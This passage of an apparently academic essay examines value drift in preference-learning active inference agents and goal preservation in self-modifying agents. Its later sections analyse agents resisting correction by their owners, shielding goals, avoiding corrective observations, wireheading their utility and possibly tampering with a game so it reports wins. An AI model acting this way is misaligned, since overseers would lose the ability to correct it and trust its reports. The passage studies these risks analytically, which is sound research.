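If the environment produces A 20% of the time, forgetting speeds up the drift. The preference for A falls to 46% after 100 observations and to 20% after 900, then usually stays within about three percentage points of that. Forgetting also makes the agent much easier to correct. About 207 observations of A in a row bring its preference back to 90%, compared with 6,300 for the agent that forgets nothing. Psychologists have used similar models for people who repeatedly predict whether a lamp will flash, and Pemantle notes that in these models the probability of each prediction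 never stops fluctuating.

When outcomes follow the agent's own preferences, forgetting has a much worse effect. The average preference for A is still 0.90, but individual agents never settle at a value between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of their preferences is 0.09 after 1,000 observations and 0.24 after 10,000, whereas without forgetting it never exceeds 0.03. Sooner or later, an agent's preference drifts close to 0 or 1. The rarer outcome then hardly ever occurs, its count shrinks by 1% at every step, and it finally stops occurring. Pemantle and Skyrms report in *Network formation by reinforcement learning* that this always happens in Pólya's urn if the urn discounts the past, so that from some point on only one colour comes up.

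Since the average can't change, an agent that begins with a 90% preference for A has a 90% chance of ending with A alone and a 10% chance of ending with B alone. With the same starting counts and no forgetting, practically no agent would even come to prefer B. Larger starting counts don't lower the 10% chance when agents forget. An agent that starts with counts of 900 for A and 100 for B forgets most of the extra counts within about 500 observations.

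With 1% forgetting, all this takes tens of thousands of observations, and with 0.1% it takes about a hundred times as long. The wait can be longer still if something pulls the process back toward the middle. In *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, Pemantle and Skyrms study a game in which six players each repeatedly choose two companions, favoring those they have met before. They prove that the six eventually split into two closed groups of three whatever the rate of forgetting, but that the waiting time can grow exponentially as the rate falls. When the players forgot half of the past at each step, the split happened in all 1,000 simulated runs. At 40% it happened in 994 runs, at 30% in 13, and at 20% in none, even after a million steps.

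Exploration could pull a preference learner back toward the outcome it neglects. If exploration fades as that outcome becomes rare, one outcome can still take over, perhaps after an extremely long time. If the agent always explores at some minimum rate, neither outcome ever disappears and the preference keeps moving.

The preferences of the Pepper agents with short memories kept shifting, like the mix of balls in an urn model that hasn't settled. The runs lasted 50 episodes, only ten times the length of the agents' memory, so we can't tell whether a single preference would eventually have taken over.

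### Telling the cases apart

In all these cases, the outcome depends on how often an agent gets A at each level of preference for A. The preference tends to rise where the agent gets A more often than the preference would suggest, and to fall where it gets A less often. Without forgetting, the preference can settle only at a level that matches how often the agent gets A. Pemantle also gives conditions under which the preference never settles at a point where the process pushes it away on both sides.

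| What determines the outcome | Chance of getting A at preferences of 20%, 50% and 90% | Without forgetting | With steady forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment alone | 20%, 20%, 20% | Moves to 20% | Hovers around 20% |
| The agent's preference, in proportion | 20%, 50%, 90% | Settles at a random value | Wanders until one outcome takes over |
| The same, with 10% random choices | 23%, 50%, 86% | Moves very slowly to 50% | Hovers around 50% |
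| Whichever outcome the agent prefers | 0%, 50%, 100% | Lock-in | Lock-in |

In the first row, the agent comes to want whatever it experiences. In the second and fourth rows, what the agent experiences depends on what it already wants, so a strong initial preference usually survives unless the agent also forgets.

A developer could find out which row applies by starting copies of an agent with different preferences and counting the outcomes each one gets before its preferences change. Nobody seems to have done this for Pepper. Sajid and colleagues started every agent with flat preferences, so their runs don't show whether an agent that started with a preference for reaching the goal tile would have kept it.

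An agent can also move from one row to another while it is running. The heating controller gets mild evenings because it prefers them, but once the boiler breaks, the weather determines how warm the evenings are. If the boiler breaks on the first day, when the controller still has its starting counts of 8, 1 and 1, it will prefer cold evenings after eight of them. If it has already had 300 mild evenings, the switch takes 308 cold ones, or about ten months. A controller that forgets 1% of its counts each evening would switch after about ten weeks, however many years of mild evenings it had counted.

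## Active inference agents with fixed preferences, and whether a preference is a belief at all

All the calculations for changing environments rest on the assumption that the agent counts its own outcomes and treats the counts as preferences. Storing a goal as a probability distribution doesn't by itself entail that experience revises it, since agents with fixed preferences store their goals this way and don't revise them. The drift argument would be much stronger if it could do without the assumption about counting.

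### Four agents that kept their goals

Torresan and colleagues had four kinds of active inference agent try to get from the top left corner of an empty 3×3 grid to the bottom right. The agents knew which tile they were on but had to learn what each of their four actions did. Each episode lasted five time steps, just long enough for the four moves of a shortest route. Six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the goal.

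The agents differed only in their preference distributions. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it out and gives more to tiles nearer the target. Each version came with or without goal shaping, in which every time step has its own target tile. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

| Preferences | Success at reaching the far corner |
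|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents, in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without shaping | About 75% of episodes |
| Hard, without shaping | About 71% of episodes |

The last two figures are estimates. The paper reports that these agents were at the goal 15% and 14.2% of the time, and an agent can be there at most 20% of the time.

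None of the 40 agents revised its preferences, although all of them kept revising their beliefs about the grid. The agents applied Bayes' rule to a model that contains observations, tiles, plans and the effects of moves. The rule doesn't update the preference distribution, which the agents use only to score their plans. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe the same separation in active inference generally: an agent has a preference prior, a model of how its surroundings change and a model of what it will observe, and it uses observations only to correct its beliefs about the environment.

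However, the agents' behaviour was not steady even with fixed preferences. Around episode 50, the success rate of the agents without shaping fell sharply and then recovered. Torresan and colleagues attribute such failures to the risk term in expected free energy, which measures how far a forecast departs from the preference. When the preference is sharp, a vague forecast departs from it less than a confident forecast of the wrong tile does.

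This effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard goal gives the target tile a probability of 92% and each of the other eight tiles 1%. A forecast that puts the agent on a wrong tile for certain has a risk of 4.61, while one spread evenly over all nine tiles has a risk of 1.91. Without shaping, the agent compares every step of a plan with the same target, so a familiar route with three steps on wrong tiles and one on the right tile has a total risk of 13.9. An untried plan of the same length, whose results the agent can't predict at all, has a total of 7.6. The agent therefore has a reason to try the unfamiliar plan even though the familiar one works. With shaping, each step of the familiar route has its own target, and its total falls to 0.3.

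Torresan and colleagues point out that this gives the agents an extra motive to explore. As the agents try neglected plans, they learn where those plans lead and stop overrating them. The agents without shaping also found all six routes to the goal, while the shaped agents kept to one, so the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path. But an observer looking for value drift might see the success rate drop at episode 50 and conclude that the agents had stopped wanting to reach the corner, even though their preferences were exactly as the designer had written them.

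### Preferences learned from an expert

An agent can also learn its preferences from an expert's observations instead of its own outcomes. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), Shin, Kim and Hwang trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs of three standard control problems. The network learned a distribution over the expert's next observation, given the current one. The agent used this distribution as its preferences while it learned to act, and its own experience did not change them.

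One of the problems, Mountain Car, shows why a designer might want this. A car has to reach a point on a hill, but it must first move away from that point. An obvious hand-written preference, a bell curve centred on the destination, penalises those first moves. Shin and colleagues report that agents with such a preference learned little, while agents with the expert's preferences learned the task. Over 50 runs, the second group scored about as well on Mountain Car as behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, though cloning did better at balancing a pole on a cart. Shin and colleagues say that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

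They also distinguish their method from earlier work in which an agent learns its preferences by interacting with its environment. The hole-seeking agents on the frozen lake could come to prefer holes because they had fallen into one. With this method, a Mountain Car agent's preference for the valley depends on how much time the expert spent there, not on how often the agent itself rolls into it.

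A fixed preference can still be wrong, because an expert's observations are imperfect evidence of what the expert wants. The expert drives away from the destination only because the car's engine is too weak to reach it directly, and the network records this as a preference. That preference is useful in the same car on the same hill, but would hinder the agent if the car had a stronger engine. The agent's preferences may also be wrong in situations the expert never met, where they depend on how the network happens to generalise.

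Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a mixed case in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*. Their simulated robots get only five episodes of expert demonstration. They then learn preferences from the expert's runs and their own, after a filter removes every unsuccessful run. The system predicts an expected future and a preferred one, and estimates the reward in each. If the preferred future would bring a reward of 5 and the expected one 3, the robot's score is 3 minus the shortfall of 2, plus a small bonus for exploration. The paper reports that these robots outperformed robots trained with other methods that combine demonstrations with trial and error.

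Here the agent's own experience does change its preferences, as under the counting rule, but failures add nothing. With such a filter, the agent on the frozen lake would not have learned a preference from its first fall. The filter needs a standard of success from outside the preferences, and this standard now serves as a final goal. If a faulty sensor reported dropped parts as delivered, the robot would learn to prefer dropping them. The expert's five demonstrations might not prevent this for long. If training weighted all episodes equally, they would make up only 0.5% of the data once the robot had added 995 episodes of its own.

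| Agents | Source of the preferences | Do the agent's own outcomes change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Torresan and colleagues | The designer | No |
| Shin and colleagues | An expert's runs | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An expert's runs and the agent's successful ones | Only if the run succeeds |
| Sajid and colleagues, on the frozen lake | Everything the agent observes | Yes |

In every row, the goal is a probability distribution or at least the output of a probabilistic model, but only the agents in the last row will adopt whatever happens to them as their goal. Goals can therefore drift under this formalism, but they don't have to.

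### Direction of fit and the dark room

One could still object that fixed preferences are a designer's shortcut. If a preference is a belief, a rational agent should revise it in light of evidence, and an agent that never does so is dogmatic. Whether this objection is right depends on whether preferences are actually beliefs or are only called beliefs.

Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is supposed to make the world match it. Sobel and Copp (2001) dispute this idea in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, where they illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the man buys salt when his list says sugar, he has made a mistake in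 his shopping, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective's list says sugar, the detective should correct the list.

Whether a preference is a belief is an especially awkward question for active inference, in which an agent acts to avoid surprise. One objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising will ever happen in it. The usual answer is that the agent measures surprise against its preferences as well as its forecasts, as in the example of body temperature. Someone who hates the dark can be certain that the room will stay dark and still be "surprised" by it in this sense.

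A small calculation shows the two roles separately. Suppose an agent in a dark room gives light a preference of 90% and dark 10%, stored as counts of 9 and 1. It knows the room will stay dark and that there is light outside. Somebody then locks the door for thirty hours, and the agent observes darkness once an hour. The table gives the expected free energy of each plan once the door reopens (lower is better).

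| Agent | Preference for light | Score of staying | Score of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the door is locked | 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| After thirty hours, with fixed preferences | 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| After thirty hours, with the counting rule | 22.5% | 0.25 | 1.49 |

Learning that the room is dark doesn't weaken the motive of the agent with fixed preferences to leave, and it goes as soon as it can. More generally, Kiefer writes in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) that desires are "driven, rather than eroded, by prediction error". By this test, a fixed preference distribution works as a desire, even though it looks like a forecast when written down.

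The agent with the counting rule has a reason to leave at first, because what it prefers differs from what it expects. But each hour in the dark moves its preference closer to what it expects, which weakens that reason. In Anscombe's terms, the agent shops from its list and then changes the list to be more like what it bought. The list still isn't a record, because the agent will use the changed version on its next trip.

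An agent can leave a dark room without preferring light. Suppose another agent has no preferences among four possible sights, one of which is darkness, and believes the other three are equally likely to be outside. Staying scores 1.39 and leaving scores 0.29, so this agent also leaves, because an even spread of outcomes is closer to its flat preferences than a single certain outcome is. Once it knows which sight is outside, both plans score 1.39 and it has no preference between them. An observer could tell which agent prefers light only by returning both to the dark room after they have learned what is outside.

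### Is drift an artefact of the word "belief"?

These examples support the sceptical view that drift results from a misleading label. On this view, the preference distribution functions as a desire, but researchers call it a "prior" and a "belief" because it has the mathematical form of one. Since beliefs ought to respond to evidence, the label makes it seem natural to let experience update the preferences. But a desire for warmth shouldn't fade because the boiler has broken.

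The argument is right about why the rule looks reasonable. A preference probability is a utility in another notation, so the same rule can be written for a reward function. An outcome with a count of n has a utility of ln n, up to a constant. The hole on the frozen lake starts with a count of 1 and a utility of 0. Its utility rises to 0.69 after one fall and 1.39 after three. The change of notation doesn't affect how the agent ranks its plans. But a designer who saw the rule in this form would want to know why the agent should get a higher reward for falling into a hole because it has already fallen into one.

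The translation also shows what is wrong with the argument, because the drift occurs in both versions. The agent heads for the hole whether its program stores a count of 4 or a utility of 1.39, and it would not return to the Frisbee if we called the numbers "desires". Its behaviour changes because of the rule, not the label, although the label may explain why somebody added the rule.

A popular explanation of active inference supports the opposite conclusion. In this explanation, a goal is a belief too rigid to revise, so when it conflicts with what the agent observes, it is easier for the agent to change the world than to revise the belief. On this account, whether a goal can drift is a matter of degree. Larger counts make a learned preference slower to shift, and a fixed preference is the limiting case of infinite counts.

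This account describes learned preferences accurately, but rigidity doesn't make something a goal. An agent that has seen a lamp fail 10,000 times has a very rigid belief that it will fail again, but does nothing to make it fail. However rigid it became, that belief would stay a forecast, because the agent uses it to predict the results of its plans. The preference for light is a goal because the agent compares those predictions with it. So an agent's forecasts and goals can each be rigid or flexible, independently of the other.

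The rigid-belief account would be more convincing for an agent that had only one distribution and used it both to predict its future and to steer toward it. In such an agent, rigidity might be all that distinguishes wanting from expecting. The account also covers many things that people would hesitate to call goals, such as addictions, phobias and biases they would gladly lose. It may accurately describe how these work in the mind, but including them makes the account less useful for deciding whether a system's values have drifted, because the definition of drift depends on who chose a goal as well as on how hard it is to change.

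Kiefer would reject the comparison with desire for a different reason. He argues that real desires need a body whose physical processes directly implement its thinking, as in living things, and that an agent simulated on a digital computer has no motivation of its own. If he is right, none of the agents here desires anything. But value drift is a change in what an agent pursues, so it doesn't require desire. The dark-room agent with the counting rule stops heading for the light whether or not it ever wanted to reach it.

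### Lewis's theorem

There is an older and more formal argument about whether a desire could be a kind of belief. David Hume held that beliefs and desires are distinct and that no belief rationally requires a desire. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), defended a version of this view, on which people are moved entirely by desire and act in the ways that serve their desires according to their beliefs. He took as his opponent someone who thinks that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. As an equation, the opponent's claim is

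V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V(A) is how much she desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is her credence, or degree of belief. Lewis called this the Desire-as-Belief Thesis and used decision theory to refute it.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe his original proof as algebraic and rather sophisticated, and Lewis himself came to think it needlessly complicated. He gave a shorter argument in a sequel in 1996, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate in a few steps:

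1. The equation holds both before and after a rational person learns something new.
2. She learns by conditionalisation. If she learns that A is true, her new credence in any claim is her old credence in that claim given A.
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A. Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement. It has some appeal because how much she desires A already depends on what things would be like if A were true.
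4. It follows that her credence that A is good must be the same whether or not she assumes that A is true. The two claims must be independent.
5. But further learning can destroy that independence, and then the equation and the invariance requirement contradict each other.

Suppose Ann wonders whether it will snow tomorrow and whether snow would be good. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Her credence that snow would be good is 50%, whether or not she assumes it will snow, so she desires snow to degree 0.5 and there is no conflict. Then a reliable forecaster tells her she can rule out the combination in which it snows and snow is good, perhaps because any snow would come as a blizzard.

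| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It snows, and snow is good | 25% | 0% |
| It snows, and snow is not good | 25% | 33% |
| It doesn't snow, but snow would be good | 25% | 33% |
| It doesn't snow, and snow would not be good | 25% | 33% |

Her credence that snow is good is now one third, so under the equation she should desire snow to degree 0.33. If she then learns that it is snowing, her credence that snow is good falls to zero, and under the equation her desire should also fall to zero. But the invariance requirement is that her desire should not change when she learns this, so she can't satisfy both the equation and the requirement.

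The argument fails only in trivial cases, for example when Ann is already certain whether it will snow. Hájek and Pettit note that it also works against looser versions of the equation, in which desire is close to the credence or proportional to it, because updating can make the two differ widely.

### Ways out

Bradley and List reply that the forecaster told Ann something about value as well as weather. They treat each possible world as a pair, the plain facts and the truth about what is good, and assume that the two are probabilistically independent. Learning plain facts then leaves purely evaluative beliefs unchanged. The equation and the invariance requirement can both hold, at least for completely specific descriptions of the facts and as long as the person learns only plain facts.

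Bradley and List think that an agent should give up the invariance requirement if facts and values are correlated in her mind. If she already took something's truth to be evidence about its value, it is no surprise that learning it is true changes how good she thinks it is. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that invariance contradicts the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis assumed. The paper doesn't completely rescue the equation, since it also refutes, without using invariance, every version that allows only two levels of goodness.

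Hájek and Pettit find a different gap in Lewis's proof, which assumes that "A is good" is the same claim whoever is considering it and whatever she has learned. If "good" partly depends on the speaker's own state of mind, as several theories of ethics hold, then Ann would be making a different claim about snow after hearing the forecast than before, and the proof fails. Lewis had seen this possibility but thought it made the position too easy to defend, because for almost any degree of desire one can find some claim with a matching credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that the defence succeeds even if it is easy. Their reply seems fair as a defence of the philosophical position, but it would be little use to an engineer, who needs to know in advance what the stored number refers to.

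In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) offers a simpler replacement that both sides could accept, namely that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. This is consistent with decision theory and still lets beliefs about value guide desire. If goodness can be only 0 or 1, the goodness Ann expects of snow, assuming that it snows, falls from 0.5 to 0 without contradiction when she hears the forecast.

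Others have tried changing the decision theory. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), strengthened Lewis's result but suggested that his opponent could escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. Williams, in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), argues that versions of the problem return in most formulations of causal decision theory, and that the only one that avoids them is objectionable for other reasons.

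### What the theorem means for learned preferences

Lewis's theorem concerns an agent whose desire for A equals its credence that A is good, so it does not apply directly to any of the active inference agents. An active inference agent can want a warm room even if its model contains no claim about what is good, and it keeps a separate forecast in which a warm room may be very unlikely. The theorem therefore doesn't show that preference distributions are incoherent, and the hole-seeking agents did not contradict themselves when they updated theirs.

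The theorem rules out one way of tying desires to beliefs, but it doesn't establish how either changes over time, so it also can't show whether a goal will last. Even if Hume and Lewis are right that desires are not beliefs, desires may change for many reasons, including a programmed rule. For example, a Humean can describe an agent that wants holes more each time it falls into one.

Lewis's argument bears on a design that somebody might propose as a cure for drift, in which the system stores its goal as ordinary beliefs about what is good and revises them only on good evidence. The argument shows that the designer can't set each desire equal to a credence in a fixed claim and expect the system to stay consistent as it learns. Setting each desire equal to expected goodness would be safer. The system would then need some way to tell what counts as evidence about goodness, and the behaviour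 of the person it serves is an obvious candidate.

Bradley and List's reply also applies here, as a choice about how to design the model. The counting rule builds in the strongest possible link between facts and values. With the heating controller's original counts, a single cold evening raises its preference for cold evenings from 10% to 18%, just because the evening occurred. A designer could instead make the controller's beliefs about temperature independent of its beliefs about what is desirable. It would then learn about the boiler and the weather from any number of cold evenings without changing its goal.

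That independence would also prevent the controller from using thermometer readings to correct a bad goal. It could learn that it was aiming at the wrong temperature only from something its model treats as evidence about value, such as the owner's complaints. The designer then has to decide in advance whether a complaint should count, and how much.

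## A self-modifying agent deciding whether to keep its goal

In the agents discussed so far, the designer alone decided in advance what could change the goal. A more capable agent might be able to edit its own program or avoid experiences that it predicts would change its preferences. Whether its goal lasts would then depend partly on how the agent evaluates the change.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

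Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including a tendency to preserve their own utility functions, unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make very few if it changed its goal to making cakes, so it has a reason to keep its current goal.

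*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the name "goal-content integrity". It gives much the same argument but restricts it to final goals, because an agent routinely changes its subgoals as it learns, as the heating controller does when it switches from the boiler to an electric heater. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If a program can make exact copies of itself, it may not matter whether any particular copy keeps running, as long as some copy has the goal.

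Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's word "drive". Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, an agent protects its goal because it has worked out that doing so is useful, and an agent that never works this out doesn't have that reason. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states explicitly that the agent must be purely fixated on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function.

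Even an agent that meets this condition may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, and Bostrom lists four kinds of reason. The first is social signalling. Suppose one program will deliver goods only if it can verify that another will pay afterwards. If the buyer's code shows that it would keep the money, the seller will refuse. The buyer could rewrite itself to value keeping its promises for its own sake, and let the seller check. The change would probably be hard to undo, because a buyer that values keeping its promises has a reason to protect that goal too.

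An agent may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Storing or processing part of a utility function uses resources, so the agent may delete a part that is very unlikely to affect any decision. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions.

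These exceptions don't contradict the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, because in each case the agent changes its goal to serve the goals it has now. The buyer rewrites itself because a deal made by an honest successor would serve its original goal better than no deal. But the exceptions do mean that if we know only that an agent is intelligent and has a final goal, we can't rule out that it will give the goal up.

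People seem much less protective of their goals. Bostrom suggests this is often because we don't know exactly what our goals are, so a change in our beliefs about them can look like a change in the goals. But he thinks we sometimes change the goals themselves willingly. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. Her final goals may already include becoming a person who cares in that way, or experiencing parenthood.

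An agent whose goals are vague or conflicting has to settle them before it can protect them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro presenting his paper, gives the example of a chess program whose owner also wants it to play checkers. The program has to decide how much weight to give each game before it acts. A utility function records that decision as numbers, which gives the program a definite goal to preserve.

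### Three ways to judge a changed self

The argument for goal-content integrity assumes that the agent judges its future by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made this assumption explicit and worked out what happens without it.

In their model, an agent acts in steps. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. To leave its goal alone, the agent chooses the utility function it already has. Each utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to what has happened so far, and the value of a plan is

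V = expected sum of γ^k × (score k steps from now)

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later scores count for less. This formula leaves two things open. One is whether the present or the future utility function supplies the scores. The other is whether the agent expects its future actions to follow its present plan or whatever its changed self would choose. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they settle these points, and name the main risk of each:

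| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Expected future actions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future goal | Either version gives the same result | Changes its goal to something trivial, then cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Those in its present plan | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present goal | Those its changed self would choose | Resists modification, including correction |

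An ignorant agent can still be intelligent. Its world model may even include the possibility of self-modification, as long as the formula it uses to rank plans leaves out the effects of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant.

### Ten days on two routes

Suppose a gathering robot values only a material called A and has ten days to work. On Route 1, it can gather 5 units of A a day. On Route 2, it can gather 8 units a day of either A or another material, B. But something on Route 2 alters the robot's program at the end of the first day, and from then on the robot values only B. For simplicity, later days count as much as earlier ones.

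The ignorant robot expects to gather 8 units of A on each of the ten days, so it takes Route 2. It gathers 8 units of A on the first day and 72 units of B on the other nine. Only the 8 units of A count toward its original goal, and it would have gathered 50 on Route 1. It never chose to change its goal, and it made no mistake about how much A there was.

The realistic robot has the same goal but foresees that it will spend nine days gathering B, which is worthless to it now. So it values Route 2 at 8 and takes Route 1. The hedonistic robot also foresees the change of goal, but it values each day's haul by the goal it will have that day, so it values Route 2 at 80 and takes it.

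| Robot | Value of Route 1 | Value of Route 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 50 | 80 | Route 2 |
| Realistic | 50 | 8 | Route 1 |
| Hedonistic | 50 | 80 | Route 2 |

Under the strict definition, the hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have at the *next* step. The 8 units of A from the first day would then add nothing, and the total would be 72, which is still more than 50.

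An observer who saw only which route each robot took could not tell the ignorant robot from the hedonistic one. Telling both robots about the change would reveal the difference. The ignorant robot's formula has no place for that information, so a designer would have to change how it plans. The hedonistic robot already had the information and took Route 2 anyway.

The realistic robot would also give up some A to protect its goal. With a shield against the alteration, it could gather 80 units of A on Route 2, so it should be willing to give up as many as 30 of them for the shield. It would have the same reason to want the shield if the "alteration" were a correction by its owner.

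However, the realistic robot would still give up its goal in some cases, because foresight only makes it weigh that loss against what it would gain. If Route 2 offered 60 units of A on the first day, the robot would take it and accept nine days of gathering B. It would also take the original Route 2 if only one day remained, since 8 is more than 5. A robot that valued each day only a third as much as the day before would take the original Route 2 as well, because Route 1 would then be worth about 7.5 in total, which is less than 8.

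### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each kind of agent. The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score. With scores between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a value of 10, the maximum. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface is supposed to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. After that, it has no reason to play well and only has to make sure nobody restores the old function.

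The hedonistic robot on Route 2 is therefore a mild case, because we offered it only one new goal. If it could choose any goal, it would prefer one it could satisfy by standing still. The theorem doesn't establish that every such agent would be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues say that some might not care whether anyone shuts them down, but they don't determine which conditions would lead to each outcome.

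The theorem about ignorant agents is weaker. It shows that such an agent gives exactly the same value to two plans with the same actions in the world, even if one plan also changes the agent's future policy. Nothing in the agent's formula favours the safe choice, so it may or may not modify itself. In the ten-day example, the ignorant robot clearly prefers Route 2, but only because of the extra A. The change of goal that comes with Route 2 has no effect on the robot's calculation.

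The theorem about realistic agents formalizes Omohundro's argument. If the agent's first policy is the best one under the realistic formula, every later policy it adopts will also choose the actions that best serve the original goal. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but it won't do so in a way that serves the original goal worse.

Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict increase, so their agent may break ties however it likes. They show that *every* best policy is essentially safe, whereas Hibbard showed that a safe one exists.

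The theorem assumes that neither the agent's observations nor the scores its utility functions give depend on its past self-modifications. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its policy, so a later version might be programmed to act badly in situations that should never come up.

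The model also lets the agent choose its action and its next goal separately. The proof relies on this, because whenever a changed policy would do worse by the original goal, the agent can take the same action in the world and keep its old policy. The robot on Route 2 doesn't have that option, because the extra A comes only with the new goal. So a realistic robot will accept the change for 60 units of A, even though it will then act badly by its original goal. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to an agent that can't get certain benefits without also changing its goal, and many real goal changes may be tied to benefits in this way. For example, a person who takes a demanding job for the money may not be able to stop ten years of that work from changing her priorities.

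Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem makes the agent safe only if the agent's original goal was right. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, and they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by this measure. If the designer got the function wrong and tries to fix it, the agent will resist. A realistic chess agent would turn down the command that sets its utility to 1, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that the program reports wins.

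### Where preference learners fit

The agents on the frozen lake could not change their goal directly, but their actions in one episode affected their goal in the next. To classify them, we need to know whether their planning accounted for this effect.

The agents on the small lake and in Pepper planned with the preferences they had at the time. Neither algorithm had a step for forecasting how the counts would change after the episode or what the agent would do as a result. In this respect, these agents resemble the ignorant agent.

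But the ignorant robot's mistake was slightly different. The robot planned for ten days and was wrong about nine of them. An agent on the lake planned only within the current episode, and its preferences didn't change until the episode ended, so a realistic agent with the same short horizon would have made the same choices. To give the lake agent a reason to protect its preferences, a designer would have to make it both plan across episodes and include the update rule in its forecasts.

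The lake agents that learned about the lake and their preferences at the same time are a partial exception. They gave actions credit for reducing uncertainty about their preferences, and that credit reflected how an observation might shift the counts. But the agents didn't consider how they would act on the new counts, and they didn't treat a change of preference as a loss. If anything, the credit would make changes more attractive, because an agent has the most to learn about outcomes it has rarely encountered.

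Everitt and colleagues say that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning don't modify their policies in the model's sense, although their behaviour changes with experience. Such an algorithm uses one fixed rule to choose each action from everything it has observed. The same seems to be true of an agent that counts outcomes. Each change in the counts can be described as a new utility function, but the agent gets it from a fixed rule and doesn't select it. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to preference learners, and what follows is an inference from the definitions. Nobody seems to have built a preference learner of this kind.

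Suppose the gathering robot now learns its preference by counting every unit of material it sees, and always gathers whichever material has the higher count. It starts with counts of 10 for A and 1 for B. On the first day of Route 2, it gathers 8 units of A but walks past 20 units of B. Its counts are then 18 and 21, so it switches to B for the remaining nine days. If the robot plans only for the first day, it has no reason to avoid the switch. If it plans for all ten days, predicts its future counts and judges the result by how much A it gathers, it faces the same choice as the realistic robot, between 8 units of A on Route 2 and 50 on Route 1.

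The agent also has easier ways to protect its preference that don't require access to its own program. An agent whose preferences depend on its observations can protect them by choosing what to observe. This one could switch off its camera while it walks past the B, or it could look at four more units of A before the day ends. The four extra units would bring the counts to 22 and 21 and let it gather A on Route 2 for all ten days.

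This would make such a robot hard to correct through experience. An owner who wanted it to gather B might plan to show it a lot of B, and the robot would have a reason to look away. If it had started with a count of 1,000 for A, it would have no such reason, because 20 units of B wouldn't change what it gathered later. So we should expect an agent to resist an experience mainly when it predicts that the experience would change what it does.

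Everitt and colleagues also claim that if value learning works by changing the agent's initial utility function as it learns more, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. They cite earlier work by Nate Soares for this and don't prove it. Similarly, they argue that exploration typically lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its tendency to explore. If they are right, adding foresight to a preference learner could stop its preferences from drifting, but it could also stop the learning that revisable preferences were meant to allow.

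### Does giving up a goal break any rule?

The theorem about realistic agents describes what an agent will do if it judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that covers almost any intelligent agent, so they need a reason why an intelligent agent would judge the future this way.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't supply one. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The claim that agents with very different goals will pursue similar means concerns only means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

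1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While an agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it.
3. After the agent has abandoned the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means to that goal.
4. So there is no time at which an agent that abandons its goal breaks the requirement.

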